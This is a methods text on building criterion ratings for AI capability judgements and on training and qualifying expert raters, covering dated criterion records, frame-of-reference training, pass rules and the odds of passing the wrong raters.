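A test result can be a bad criterion too. A system may fail because it had a poor prompt or lacked a tool, or succeed because the exam questions and answers were in its training data. If it succeeds in seven of ten attempts, the right yes/no rating depends on the success rate the rubric requires. Many results, like the manicure, also still need an expert to grade them. Despite these problems, a careful test is the best criterion for a capability judgement because it can show that all the experts are wrong.

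### Choosing the cases

The cases should cover every point on the scale. For each element of a four-level rubric, McClellan's estimates include eight clear examples, two at each level, and six borderline ones, such as a high 2 or a low 3. With only one example of a level, trainees may mistake an irrelevant feature of it for the reason it got that rating. If the only task rated 1 is manual, for instance, they may conclude that all manual tasks should be rated 1.

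Borderline cases help explain where one level ends and the next begins, but McClellan recommends fairly clear-cut cases for testing observers. Raters would fail a test full of borderline cases for differing only slightly from the committee.

Each case needs a written explanation of why it received its rating and not one a point higher or lower. In McClellan's example of a science lesson on pollination, the teacher's questioning earns "effective" because most of the questions are open, but not "highly effective", because the teacher never asks pupils to explain their reasoning. Writing the reasons also helps to catch errors. One scorer told McClellan that if the scorers had little to say in support of a rating, it was a sign that they should watch the video again.

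When a committee is split, McClellan advises the leader to find out why instead of choosing a score. If the rubric's wording caused the disagreement, the committee can clarify it and return to the case. If members still can't agree, they should leave the case out of the training and qualification sets, since there is no agreed score to compare raters' scores with.

Leaving out cases on which the committee disagrees makes a qualification set easier than the study. Suppose a committee considers 50 tasks and drops the ten it disagrees on. A rater who judges 90% of the clear tasks correctly, but only 60% of the disputed ones, should score about 90% on the qualification set. If the study contains the same mixture as the original 50 tasks, the rater will be right only 84% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how many cases they dropped and what those cases had in common.

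### How errors in the criterion affect good raters

If 10% of the criterion ratings are wrong, a faultless rater gets 90%. For a rater who also makes mistakes, the effect depends on whether those mistakes coincide with the criterion's. On a yes/no question, the two match when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

measured agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

where a is the rater's true accuracy and c is the criterion's. A rater who is right 85% of the time, checked against a criterion that is right 90% of the time, gets 78% (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1). That rater would fail an 80% pass mark that he or she deserved to clear. On a longer scale the figure would be slightly lower, because two wrong scores can also differ from each other.

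Errors that a rater shares with the committee raise the rater's score. A rater who makes exactly the same mistakes as the committee gets 100%, ten points more than the rater who makes none. This could easily happen if both learned about AI from the same colleagues. In the eye study, using the majority vote as the criterion would have penalised a rater for correctly spotting the cases that the vote missed.

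Researchers can look for criterion errors by checking where otherwise accurate raters disagree with the criterion. If eight of ten such raters rate a task 3 and the criterion is 2, the researchers should recheck the criterion. They shouldn't simply replace it with the raters' answer, because the raters may share a misconception. They should reread the written reasons or, for a capability judgement, test a system.

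### Why criterion ratings for AI need a date

Each criterion judgement about AI capability needs a reference date, because a correct judgement can become wrong within months. The criterion for an output grade can last for years, since the output, such as a legal memo, stays the same even if the law changes. The OECD (2025) states that the ratings of AI systems in its scales comparing AI with human abilities were finalised in November 2024 and reflect the technology of that time.

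A rubric needs to specify the kinds of AI system being rated as well as a date, because otherwise one expert may have a chatbot in mind and another a laboratory robot. The OECD lists the kinds of system its ratings cover, including language models, social agents and robots. For a criterion rating, it is better to name the specific systems, with their versions and tools, so that someone else can repeat the test.

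Consider this task: "Given a bug report and the code of a medium-sized program, find the fault, correct it and check that the program's tests pass." On an illustrative scale, 1 means that AI can do no useful part of the task and 2 means that it can do part of it. A rating of 3 means that AI can do the whole task but often needs correction, and 4 means that it seldom does. The criterion record might look like this:

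| | July 2022 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed | Claude Code, an AI agent that can read and edit files and run tests |
| Criterion rating | 2 | 4 |
| Reason | It could suggest a correction once the programmer had found the fault | It can find the fault, correct it and run the tests |
| Why not 3? | A person had to find the fault and run the tests | A person may review the work but seldom has to correct it |

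An expert who rates this task 4 in 2026 is right, but will look two points too lenient if the researchers still use the criterion rating of 2 from 2022. An expert who stopped following AI in 2022 will rate it 2 and match the criterion exactly. If six of the 20 criterion ratings in a qualification set are outdated in this way, an up-to-date rater who makes no mistakes scores 70%, while the out-of-date expert can score 100%. Because AI systems mostly improve, outdated criterion ratings consistently favour raters who haven't kept up with the field.

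Reviewing the criterion ratings shortly before each round of the study is safer than asking raters to judge AI as it stood on the reference date, because people find it hard to set aside what they have learned since. Tasks at the top of the scale will seldom need to change, so the review can concentrate on the others, beginning with the borderline cases. The committee can use the written reasons for each rating to decide what to check. For example, Copilot's rating of 2 depended on a person having to find the fault, so the committee should reconsider that rating as soon as a system can find the fault unaided. It should keep the old rating on file with its date, because researchers will need it to interpret judgements that experts made at the time.

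## Training raters with practice examples and feedback

Once researchers have up-to-date criterion ratings, they can set some examples aside for the qualification set and use others to train raters. In most of the training, raters score an example, learn what score it should have had, and try another. The evidence on how well this works comes mainly from studies of people who rate employees, essays or medical trainees, and none of the experiments below trained anyone to rate AI.

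### A training session

The trainer starts with the rubric, which for a capability judgement includes the reference date and the AI systems that raters should have in mind. Raters then study benchmarks, which are examples shown with their criterion rating and the reasons for it. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014), scorers of a school writing test in Georgia studied 18 benchmark essays for each of four aspects of writing. The essays covered all five points on the scale. A few were near the boundary between two scores, such as one that three experts had scored 2 and a fourth had scored 3, so that scorers could see the range of quality each score covered.

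*Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of specialist search-dog handlers, concludes that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some handlers.

Raters practise on examples without seeing the correct scores. Each rater should settle on a score alone before looking at the correct one, because people who have seen the answer easily believe they would have got it right. Raczynski's scorers practised on ten essays for each aspect of writing. After scoring each essay, they read a note explaining the correct score, and they kept a list of essays to discuss with the trainer.

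When a rater's answer differs from the criterion rating, the trainer needs to know why. Suppose an expert in 2026 gives the bug-fixing task from the previous section a 2, and the criterion rating is 4. If the expert thinks that no AI system can run a program's tests, the expert lacks a fact about current technology. If the expert marked the task down because a programmer would still look over the result, the expert has misapplied the rubric, which allows for review at level 4. The expert may also have evidence that the criterion rating is wrong, in which case the trainer should pass that evidence to the committee instead of defending the rating.

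Discussing scores during practice does little harm. Baker and O'Neil's rule against discussing and changing scores protects the study's data, which don't include practice scores. The trainer should still collect everyone's first answers before the discussion starts, or the quieter raters' mistakes may go unnoticed.

Raters then repeat the exercise with new examples. Here is an illustrative schedule for AI experts who will rate short task descriptions on a scale from 1 to 4:

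| Activity | Time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric, reference date and AI systems | 30 minutes | None |
| Annotated benchmarks, three for each point on the scale | 60 minutes | 12 |
| First practice round, with the answer and reasons after each score | 60 minutes | 10 |
| Group review of the examples that raters missed most | 30 minutes | From the first round |
| Second practice round | 60 minutes | 10 new ones |
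| Individual review with the trainer | 30 minutes | From both rounds |

That is four and a half hours, not counting breaks, and 32 examples. Real courses vary a great deal. In *Enhancing Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety Performance*, twelve hospital staff who rated teamwork spent 10 minutes on common errors, 40 on the rating form and 60 comparing and discussing their ratings. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, anaesthesiologists attended a two-day session and then had individual coaching, using 24 videos with consensus ratings.

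Practising output grading can take much longer. If each comparison takes over an hour, as in GDPval, 20 practice comparisons would take more than 20 hours. Researchers could use extracts from longer outputs, but raters would then get no practice at weighing the strengths and weaknesses of a whole piece of work.

Raters may not need to train as a group. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced scorers to work through the material either together or at their own pace, with two individual meetings with a trainer. The 62 who stayed then scored 50 new essays, and the two methods appeared equally effective. However, the experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference and a 66% chance of detecting a medium one, according to a simplified calculation. Self-paced training is a reasonable choice for busy experts in different countries, as long as each can ask a trainer about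 the answers.

### What the training should teach

Personnel psychologists have compared several kinds of training for managers and others who rate people's work. Rater error training warns raters about common faults, such as leniency or the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. Performance dimension training explains the qualities on the rating form, and sometimes has raters help design the form. Behavioural observation training teaches raters to notice and record what someone does before judging it.

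Frame-of-reference training is meant to teach all raters the same standard. Raters learn what each quality means and see examples of good, middling and poor performance. They then rate practice examples and learn how their ratings differ from the experts'. The session described above is mostly this kind of training.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and found a smaller improvement of 0.50 standard deviations. On the same assumption, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. The later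 estimate seems the better guide because it uses much more evidence, although the two analyses also differed in how they measured accuracy.

The measured effect of training depends partly on how accuracy is defined. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater's scores on each quality rise and fall with the experts' scores. Because this is a correlation, a rater can do well on it while being too lenient throughout, as Rater B was in the earlier table. A gain on this measure therefore doesn't show that training has corrected scores that are too high or too low overall.

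Behavioural observation training also improved accuracy in the 1994 analysis. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports that the analysis found an effect of 0.77 on rating accuracy and 0.49 on observation accuracy, although few studies had tested this training.

The right training also depends on the form raters will fill in. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, had 144 students rate videos of managers talking to a difficult subordinate. Some judged the managers on seven-point scales, and others counted how often particular behaviours occurred. Training in a shared standard worked best for the seven-point scales, but only training in observation improved the accuracy of the counts. Similarly, an expert who rates a legal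 memo from 1 to 5 needs to learn what separates one score from the next, while one who counts its legal errors needs practice in finding them.

Combining training methods may help. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave 85 students one of three specialised courses, a full course that covered all the material, or no training. Students who took the full course came closest to the experts' ratings of how well an employee performed job tasks. They were no better than the other groups at rating how helpful the employee was to the organisation more generally, although a second study with 42 employees found an improvement in those ratings too. Each student group had fewer than 20 people, and the full course covered more than the others, so the combination itself may not explain the results.

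Practice seems to improve raters' accuracy more than lectures do. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) compared the separate parts of frame-of-reference training with a control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The instructional content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, also found evidence that feedback without a lecture improves some types of accuracy.

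McCusker and Hauenstein's result is a reason to be careful about using inter-rater agreement to evaluate training. If they had looked only at agreement, they would have concluded that the instruction worked. When time is short, it makes sense to cut the presentation before the practice.

### Why warnings about errors can make raters less accurate

Rater error training began with psychologists' assumption that a rater who gave many high scores, or gave the same person similar scores for every quality, was likely making an error. Such scores can be accurate, because some groups contain mostly good performers and some people are good at everything.

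Suppose an AI system writes a memo that deserves 4 out of 5 for accuracy, 4 for clarity and 4 for organisation. A rater who has just heard about the halo effect may find three identical scores suspicious and give 4, 3 and 2 instead. These scores show less sign of the halo effect, but they are wrong by an average of one point. A warning about leniency could also make scores less accurate in a study where AI can do most of the tasks, because a rater who was correctly giving many high scores might start lowering some of them.

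Raczynski describes a 1980 study in which Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 students to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training. When the students rated two instructors, those with error training showed less leniency and less halo, but they were significantly less accurate than both other groups. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that a training course reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged.

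The patterns are almost unrelated to accuracy. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of these supposed errors and measures of accuracy. They advise against using the error measures instead of checking accuracy directly.

Researchers still have reason to address leniency when a rater consistently scores above a criterion, because the comparison is evidence that the scores are too high. The scores alone are not enough to infer leniency.

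Some warnings are probably still useful. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that the effect of error training on accuracy depends on its focus. Telling graders to judge each memo against the rubric, and not against the previous memo, is an instruction about how to judge, whereas telling them to use the whole scale prescribes a pattern of scores whether or not the memos deserve it.

### When the raters are already experts

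Most of the experiments above used students, who had few professional habits to change. The results for working doctors are less encouraging. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, found 14 studies that trained senior physicians to assess junior ones. Ten found no effect and four found an improvement. Four of the 14 studies covered technical skills, such as tying surgical knots, and none of those found a benefit.

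Many of these studies were too small to detect a moderate improvement. In one, surgeons with intensive training matched the expert consensus 88% of the time, compared with 80% for those who took a shorter course, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the only study that Vergis and colleagues considered high in quality, physicians agreed more with one another about videos of clinical encounters after a four-day workshop, and the improvement lasted eight months. But greater agreement does not necessarily mean that their ratings became more accurate.

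Later evidence is also mixed. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review, describes an experiment in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students examining patients. Some had first attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four recordings. Those who attended scored more severely than the others but no more accurately. *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* reports that an online course for people assessing physical therapy students improved accuracy more than a control condition did. Among assessors with low agreement at the start, those who took the course still outperformed the control group at a follow-up.

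Experts' own standards are one likely obstacle to training. *Workplace-based assessment* suggests that rater training often disappoints because it teaches people to use a form while ignoring their existing theories of good performance. For example, a lawyer may have spent 20 years refusing to send out any memo that needs an edit. If the rubric gives full marks to a memo that needs light editing, the lawyer has to set aside that standard when rating, even though it serves clients well.

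Trainers can learn what standards experts already use by asking them to score two or three examples before seeing the rubric and to write down their reasons. The trainer can then show each expert exactly where those standards differ from the rubric's. Experts who think the rubric is mistaken should raise this during training. Otherwise, they may keep using their old standards without saying so.

Training may not change how some experts rate. In *Teaching raters to see* (Setnik, Park and colleagues, 2026), three specialists learned to rate a conversational technique that instructors use after medical simulations. All three had used and taught the technique for over ten years. They took a two-hour online course with immediate feedback, rated 22 recordings, and met to discuss their differences. One trainee's ratings correlated at 0.70 with another trainee's, but at only 0.26 and 0.24 with those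 of the two experts who set the standard. The pilot didn't test the raters before training, so it can't show whether the course helped anyone. But it does show that a rater with long experience can take a careful course and still be far from the standard.

AI experts making capability judgements also need current knowledge of systems outside their own subfield. A specialist in machine translation, for example, may know little about what robots can do with their hands. Explaining the rubric again won't fix errors caused by this gap. In their chapter for the OECD, Baker and O'Neil suggest describing to raters how the systems work, or what kinds of output they have produced and how they have been used.

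Researchers could send experts a short, dated briefing before training. For each system, it could list the tools available and give examples of recent successes and failures. Including failures is important because a briefing made from companies' demonstrations could make the whole panel too optimistic. The examples should not overlap with the study tasks, or the briefing will give away some of the answers.

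Experts who grade outputs need less of this background because they have the work in front of them, but they still need to know the subject well enough to notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

### Whether experience predicts accuracy

Rating experience may matter less than expected. In a 2016 article in *Language Testing*, Yigal Attali of the Educational Testing Service compared experienced essay raters with new ones recruited from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Forty-eight people scored 20 practice essays on a six-point scale and saw the correct score after each one. They did not discuss the scores or receive explanations of them, and the session took 32 minutes on average.

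Eighteen of the new raters passed an accuracy threshold, and 14 then scored 100 new essays. Attali compared them with 16 professional raters who had each been scoring thousands of essays for at least nine months. The two groups gave similar average scores. Differences in severity between raters accounted for 5% of the variance in the new raters' scores and 10% in the professionals'. Other kinds of error accounted for 34% of the variance in the new raters' scores and 27% in the professionals'.

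The professionals' scores had a median correlation of 0.88 with the criterion, compared with 0.77 for the new raters' scores. This comparison favours the professionals because Attali calculated the criterion from their own scores. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well their scores correlated with two outside measures, the examinees' scores on a second essay and on a test of reading and reasoning.

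Attali kept fewer than a third of the original 48 people for the comparison, so the result may owe more to selection than to training. It doesn't show that half an hour of training can replace months of experience. Attali thinks the feedback taught people where one score ends and the next begins, since no essay received more than three different scores from the 14 new raters. In a 1961 study, 53 untrained readers scored essays on a nine-point scale, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. The longer scale and larger group would account for some of the extra disagreement, but probably not all of it.

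Among the 14 new raters, points earned in training predicted later accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.73 between points and closeness to the criterion. Previous grading experience was a weaker guide. People who reported extensive experience earned a median of 41 points in training, against 34 for those with none, but only six people reported extensive experience, and the differences could easily have been due to chance.

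Training can also close an early gap between new and experienced raters. Attali describes a 1998 study by Sara Weigle of eight new and eight experienced raters. Before training, the new raters varied more in severity and were less consistent. Afterwards, the two groups were similar, though Raczynski points out that individual raters still differed in severity.

These studies are about essays, which most educated adults can judge to some extent. A person with no legal training can't learn to recognise a misused precedent by grading 20 practice memos. Raters therefore still need subject knowledge to grade specialist work, and they need knowledge of current AI to judge what it can do. But a professorship or a long career is poor evidence that someone can apply a particular rubric. Researchers can invite raters based on their credentials, then keep those who score well on examples.

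### What practice scores can't show

Raters' accuracy usually rises during training, but part of the rise may come from remembering the answers to repeated examples. Suppose a rater would correctly score 60% of new examples. If the trainer reuses 20 old examples and the rater remembers the answers to ten, we would expect the rater to get 16 of the 20 right, or 80%, without having become any better at applying the rubric.

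Repetition can raise scores even without feedback. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested how accurately people remembered events in an 18-minute film before training, after it and a month later. Scores rose each time, and the type of training made no difference. Familiarity with the test is a plausible explanation. Setnik and colleagues likewise warn that using the same recordings for both training and measuring reliability may have affected their results.

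Using new examples in each practice round reduces this problem, but scores may still rise simply because the second round is easier. Researchers can check for this by having half the raters start with one set and half with the other, then seeing whether scores improve in both orders.

A rater can also learn an explanation without learning when to apply it. Suppose the trainer explains that "book a follow-up appointment" gets a 2 because the AI system has no access to the clinic's calendar. The rater may rate that task correctly the next time it appears, and even repeat the reason, but still give a 4 to "move a customer's delivery to Friday" when the system has no access to the delivery schedule. Researchers therefore have to test the rater's understanding of the rule about tools with a task the trainer has never discussed.

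## Testing raters on examples they have not seen

A qualification test applies this idea to the whole rubric. At the Educational Testing Service (ETS), raters first practise scoring and discuss their scores. Each rater must then score a final set alone before scoring real tests.

### Why the test is separate from practice

The test should estimate how often a rater will match the criterion on the study set, where raters aren't given the answers. Practice scores can't provide that estimate, because remembered answers and the trainer's hints can inflate them. Practice scores can help rank trainees, as they did for the Mechanical Turk raters, but may still poorly predict how many mistakes each trainee will make.

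Raters must not get feedback until the test is over. If a rater learns after the third of 20 tasks that the AI system can't open the clinic's calendar, they score the other 17 with knowledge they lacked for the first three, so their total doesn't measure how well they rate with or without that knowledge. Feedback also gives raters answers they could pass on to colleagues who take the test later.

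Raters should take the test alone, because two people who get 16 out of 20 together may include one who would have got 12. Researchers also need to decide whether raters may look things up or consult an AI system, and the rule should be the same in the test as in the study.

### What pass rules let through

In essay scoring on a six-point scale, a trainee may have to give the exact score on at least 25 of 50 essays and miss by more than one point on no more than two. This rule allows many small errors but very few large ones. A rater who misses by more than one point on only 5% of essays would exceed the limit on large errors 46% of the time.

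It also ignores the direction of the errors. Someone who scores 25 essays correctly and the other 25 one point too high will pass, even though their average score is half a point too high. That could change the conclusion of a study that reports how well AI can do a set of tasks. Researchers can prevent this by also limiting the average signed difference from the criterion, for example to a quarter of a point.

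The MET project's *Initial Year 2 Findings from the Measures of Effective Teaching Project* gives the rules for four systems of scoring videos of school lessons:

| System | Scale | Rule | Passed within two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for Teaching | 1 to 4 | At least 50% exact, and no more than 25% of scores two or more points off | 83% |
| CLASS | 1 to 7 | At least 70% within one point | 82% |
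| PLATO, for English lessons | 1 to 4 | At least 70% exact, and no more than 10% two or more points off | 71% |
| MQI, for mathematics lessons | 1 to 3 | A limit on the difference between the rater's average and the correct average | 56% |

Under the CLASS rule, a rater who is one point too high on every score gets 100%. A limit on averages can also miss serious errors. A rater who gives a 3 and a 1 to lessons that deserve a 1 and a 3 has the right average. The Framework for Teaching lets a quarter of the scores be at least two points off. On the illustrative AI scale from earlier, a two-point error could mean saying that AI can do a whole task when it can do no useful part of it.

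*Foundations of Observation* (2016), a Gates Foundation guide for school districts, reports that the CLASS developers lowered the share of scores that had to be within one point from 80% to 70% so that more people would pass. It also warns that a pass mark is not meant to guarantee that people pass. Researchers who run short of raters may feel the same pressure to lower the mark. If they do so after seeing the results, they should report the original mark and how many people met it.

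A rater's percentage score is also less informative if most examples have the same criterion rating. Suppose 60% of the tasks in a qualification set deserve a 4. A rater who understands half the tasks and gives a 4 to all the others will score about 80% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). If each of the four ratings applied to a quarter of the tasks, the same rater would score about 63%. A balanced set is therefore a better test of understanding. The overall score on a balanced set doesn't estimate accuracy in a study where most tasks deserve a 4, but researchers can estimate it by calculating accuracy separately for each rating and weighting the results by the mix they expect.

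### How often the wrong people pass

Suppose the pass mark is 80% exact agreement with the criterion, or 16 out of 20 examples. A trainee who would match the criterion on 70% of examples in the long run has a 24% chance of passing. A better rater, whose long-run rate is 85%, still has about a one in six chance of failing.

The last column below assumes that half the trainees are 70% raters and half are 85% raters.

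| Test | 70% rater passes | 85% rater passes | Share of 70% raters among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, 8 needed | 38% | 82% | 32% |
| 20 examples, 16 needed | 24% | 83% | 22% |
| 20 examples, best of two attempts | 42% | 97% | 30% |
| 50 examples, 40 needed | 8% | 88% | 8% |
| 50 examples, best of two attempts | 15% | 99% | 13% |

Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If researchers require 17 out of 20, the weaker rater's chance of passing falls from 24% to 11%, but the better rater's falls from 83% to 65%. A longer test reduces both kinds of mistake.

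Researchers can pass or fail some trainees before they finish a long test. They could give each trainee 20 examples, pass anyone who gets at least 18 right and fail anyone who gets 13 or fewer. The rest would score another 30 and need at least 40 of the 50 right to pass. A rater who is right 70% of the time would pass about 10% of the time, and one who is right 85% of the time would pass about 88% of the time, almost the same as if both had scored all 50. Either rater would score an average of only 37 examples.

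These calculations treat each score as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for 20 unrelated task descriptions, but much less so for ten sub-scores on each of two legal memos, because a rater who misjudges a memo can get all ten of its sub-scores wrong. The Gates Foundation's guide recommends at least 10 scores per rater and warns against relying on a single video.

Errors in the criterion make the test harder for good raters to pass. The 85% rater in the earlier example matched an imperfect criterion only 78% of the time, which would cut the chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20 from 83% to 54%. Before setting a high pass mark, researchers should consider how accurate the criterion ratings are likely to be.

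For capability judgements, a test of 50 short task descriptions may take an expert two or three hours. A test of 50 items can be impractical for output grading, since 50 comparisons like GDPval's would take over a week of full-time work. Researchers may then have to use a short test and rely more on checks during the study.

### Second attempts

The weaker rater has a 76% chance of failing a 20-example test and a 58% chance (0.76 × 0.76) of failing two, which leaves a 42% chance of passing at least one. With unlimited attempts, almost anyone would eventually pass.

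There are still good reasons to allow a second attempt. One in six raters with a long-run rate of 85% fails the first test by bad luck, and others may have misunderstood a single rule that a trainer can explain in five minutes. The Gates Foundation's guide recommends at least two attempts, with feedback and further practice in between. The 42% figure assumes that this practice has no effect. If it raises a rater's long-run rate from 70% to 80%, the rater has a 63% chance of passing the second test and deserves the pass more than before.

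The second test needs new examples because the trainee has heard the answers to the first. Researchers who want a 50-example test and one retest therefore need 100 examples with criterion ratings, in addition to those they use in training.

The two sets should cover the same kinds of task and be equally difficult. It is hard to judge whether they are equally difficult by reading them, so researchers can swap the order for half the trainees, as with practice sets, and compare the pass rates. If 80% pass one set and 55% pass the other, the sets probably differ in difficulty, although with a dozen trainees a gap that large could easily be due to chance.

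### Whether the test predicts later accuracy

Palermo, in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), studied 1,329 people who scored short written answers from English tests in the United States. To qualify, a rater had to match the correct score, on a scale from 0 to 2, for at least 7 of 10 answers in one of two sets. A rater who was off by two points on any answer failed that set. Apart from the two-point rule, this was an easy test. A rater who matches the correct score 60% of the time in the long run would reach 7 out of 10 on at least one of the two sets 62% of the time.

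During the real scoring, about one answer in 20 already had an expert score, and the raters did not know which ones. Palermo analysed the 644,670 scores they gave these answers. On average, their scores differed from the expert's by 0.15 points, which is about the same as being one point off on one answer in seven.

Raters who scored higher on the qualification test were only slightly more accurate later. Each extra percentage point was associated with an improvement of less than 0.001 points. Even between raters who scored 70% and 100%, the difference would therefore be fewer than three one-point errors in 100 answers. Raters who qualified despite a two-point miss were later about 0.02 points less accurate than others with similar exact agreement.

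Scoring experience, level of education and current work as a teacher had no clear effect on accuracy, though the estimates don't rule out small effects. Raters with nine or more scoring projects were 0.011 points more accurate than those with fewer than four (95% interval from 0.005 points less accurate to 0.027 more). Experience could matter about as much as a two-point miss in qualification. The study supports testing people instead of relying on their CVs, but it doesn't show that their backgrounds are irrelevant.

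It probably also understates what the test achieved. Palermo could follow only people who had qualified, so the data don't show how badly the others would have scored. Every rater had at least a four-year degree and marked short school answers. Specialist knowledge could matter more for harder material. Palermo cites a study of biology marking by Suto and colleagues (2011), in which the relation between education and accuracy differed for answers that took more thought to evaluate.

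Once raters had qualified, differences between them explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Differences between the pupils' answers explained 22%, because some answers were hard for everyone. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems*, which reanalyses the MET project's data, finds something similar for lesson videos, where differences between raters explained less than 10% of the variation in their errors. Most of the rest came from raters doing well on one video and badly on the next.

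*Monitoring Rater Quality* estimates that researchers would often need more than 20 videos to be confident that a rater can tell lessons of ordinary quality apart, but a typical certification test has about five. It concludes that such tests are inadequate for screening raters. That seems right for fine distinctions between raters. But the raters it studied had passed a certification test, and someone who had misunderstood the whole rubric might have been much easier to detect.

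Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, is more favourable to short tests. In that study, 45 raters scored a 75-essay test and then another 100 essays. Those who did better on the test also scored more accurately afterwards, and the full test predicted this better than shorter ones. Tests of 10 essays still gave the same pass or fail result as the full test 87% of the time, but the significance of that agreement depends on the pass rate. If 87% of the raters passed the full test, passing everyone would have matched its results equally often.

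Ricker-Pedley also found that a ban on large misses worked poorly in short tests, perhaps because short tests give raters few chances to make one. A rater who makes a large miss on 3% of essays has a 26% chance of making at least one in 10 essays, but a 90% chance in 75. Palermo's results suggest that large misses are still worth noticing, so a sensible compromise is to give extra examples to anyone who makes one instead of failing them immediately.

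In *Rater Certification Tests*, Attali (2019) likewise expects these tests to have fairly low reliability and reports data that support this. This may be partly because people who have just taken the same course are quite similar, which lowers reliability coefficients as a narrow range of examples does. Such a test can still be used to screen out people who have clearly misunderstood the rubric, but it is much less useful for choosing between a trainee who got 17 right and one who got 18.

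A pass is also valid only for a limited time. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) found in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* that a short qualifying test influenced experienced essay raters for at least three days of scoring. Experts therefore may not need a new test every day, but this finding is little guide to how long a pass stays valid in a study that runs for months.

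### Testing what experts know about AI

In their OECD chapter, Baker and O'Neil recommend a test of AI knowledge. It could include questions about which of the study's systems can run the code they write, or what a particular agent could still do without web access. Questions about known failures would help identify people whose knowledge comes mainly from product announcements. The researchers should date the answer key, since an expert who has used a newer version of a system may be right to disagree with the key.

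It makes sense to give this test before the rubric training. Ten multiple-choice questions take a few minutes, and someone who does badly can read the briefing on current systems and then try a different set. Teaching raters missing facts is usually easier than teaching them to apply the scale.

The knowledge test can't replace the rating test. *Monitoring Rater Quality* notes early evidence from classroom observation that other measures of a rater's ability, such as knowledge of the rubric, can be unrelated to scoring accuracy. An AI expert may answer every question about a system correctly and still refuse to give a 4 to anything less than perfect. Researchers can compare results from the two tests. If people with high knowledge scores match the criterion no better than others, the knowledge test is useful for deciding who needs the briefing, but a low score is a poor reason to exclude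 anyone.

### How many people to train

Baker and O'Neil don't say how many extra people to train, but the MET project's average pass rate of 77% is a possible starting point. At that rate, a study that needs 12 raters would have to train about 16 people to expect 12 passes. But the pass rate varies by chance, and 16 trainees would produce at least 12 raters only 70% of the time. With 18 trainees, the chance rises to 90%. If the pass rate were 56%, as it was for MQI, the study would need about 27 trainees for the same 90% chance.

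These figures come from people who rated lessons, so a small trial with AI experts would give a better estimate. Researchers should also allow for people who pass and then drop out.

If 15 people pass and the study needs 12, there is little reason to choose the 12 highest scorers, because small differences in test scores are mostly luck. The researchers could instead keep all 15, choose 12 at random and hold the others in reserve, or choose the 12 who together have the widest range of backgrounds.

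People who fail can do the compiling and summarising that Baker and O'Neil suggest, such as collecting published test results for the briefing or checking that task descriptions are complete. They should not set criterion ratings or lead the training. It is best to agree on this work, and on payment for the training, before anyone takes the test. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to make an exception for a well-known professor who has given up two days and scored 12 out of 20.

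### When the test removes people who disagree

A qualification test favors raters who agree with the criterion, so if the criterion is a committee's opinion, the test can also exclude experts who understand the rubric but disagree with the committee about AI.

Suppose the committee is optimistic about AI agents, and 6 of the 20 qualification tasks depend on whether agents can work reliably without supervision. An expert who doubts this rates those six tasks lower than the committee does. Even if the expert matches the committee on all the others, the score is 14 out of 20 and the expert fails. If a third of the trainees have the same doubts, they will all fail, and the remaining raters will agree with one another unusually well. Recruiting people with varied backgrounds, as Baker and O'Neil advise, does little good if the test then screens out people whose views differ from the committee's.

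Written reasons can help show whether a rater disagrees with a score or has misunderstood the rubric. The Gates Foundation's guide suggests asking raters to explain some of their scores and looking for signs of a "competing framework". This is a fault when people rate teaching, because the rubric defines what counts as good teaching. In a capability judgement, the rubric defines what a 4 means, but raters must still judge whether a system deserves one. An expert who gives a low score after assuming that a 4 rules out any human review has misread the rubric, but one who gives it because the agent often deletes files by mistake may know something that the committee doesn't.

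Researchers can investigate the second kind of disagreement by running the system on the task. If the test shows the committee was wrong, or doesn't settle the matter, they should remove the task from the qualification set and recalculate everybody's score. For output grading, where no such test is possible, they could have a second committee with different backgrounds rate the disputed examples without seeing the first committee's scores.

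Researchers can also measure how much excluding the raters who failed the qualification test affected the study. Those who failed could rate a random sample of the study tasks, and the researchers would keep these ratings separate from the main data. If the 14 people who passed say, on average, that AI can do 60% of the sampled tasks, and the six who failed say 30%, the average for all 20 is 51%. Excluding the six would then have raised the panel's estimate by nine percentage points.

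## Checking that a rater stays consistent during the study

Raters who pass the qualification test can still do worse once the study begins. They may get tired, slowly become stricter or more lenient, or answer the same question differently on different days without knowing why.

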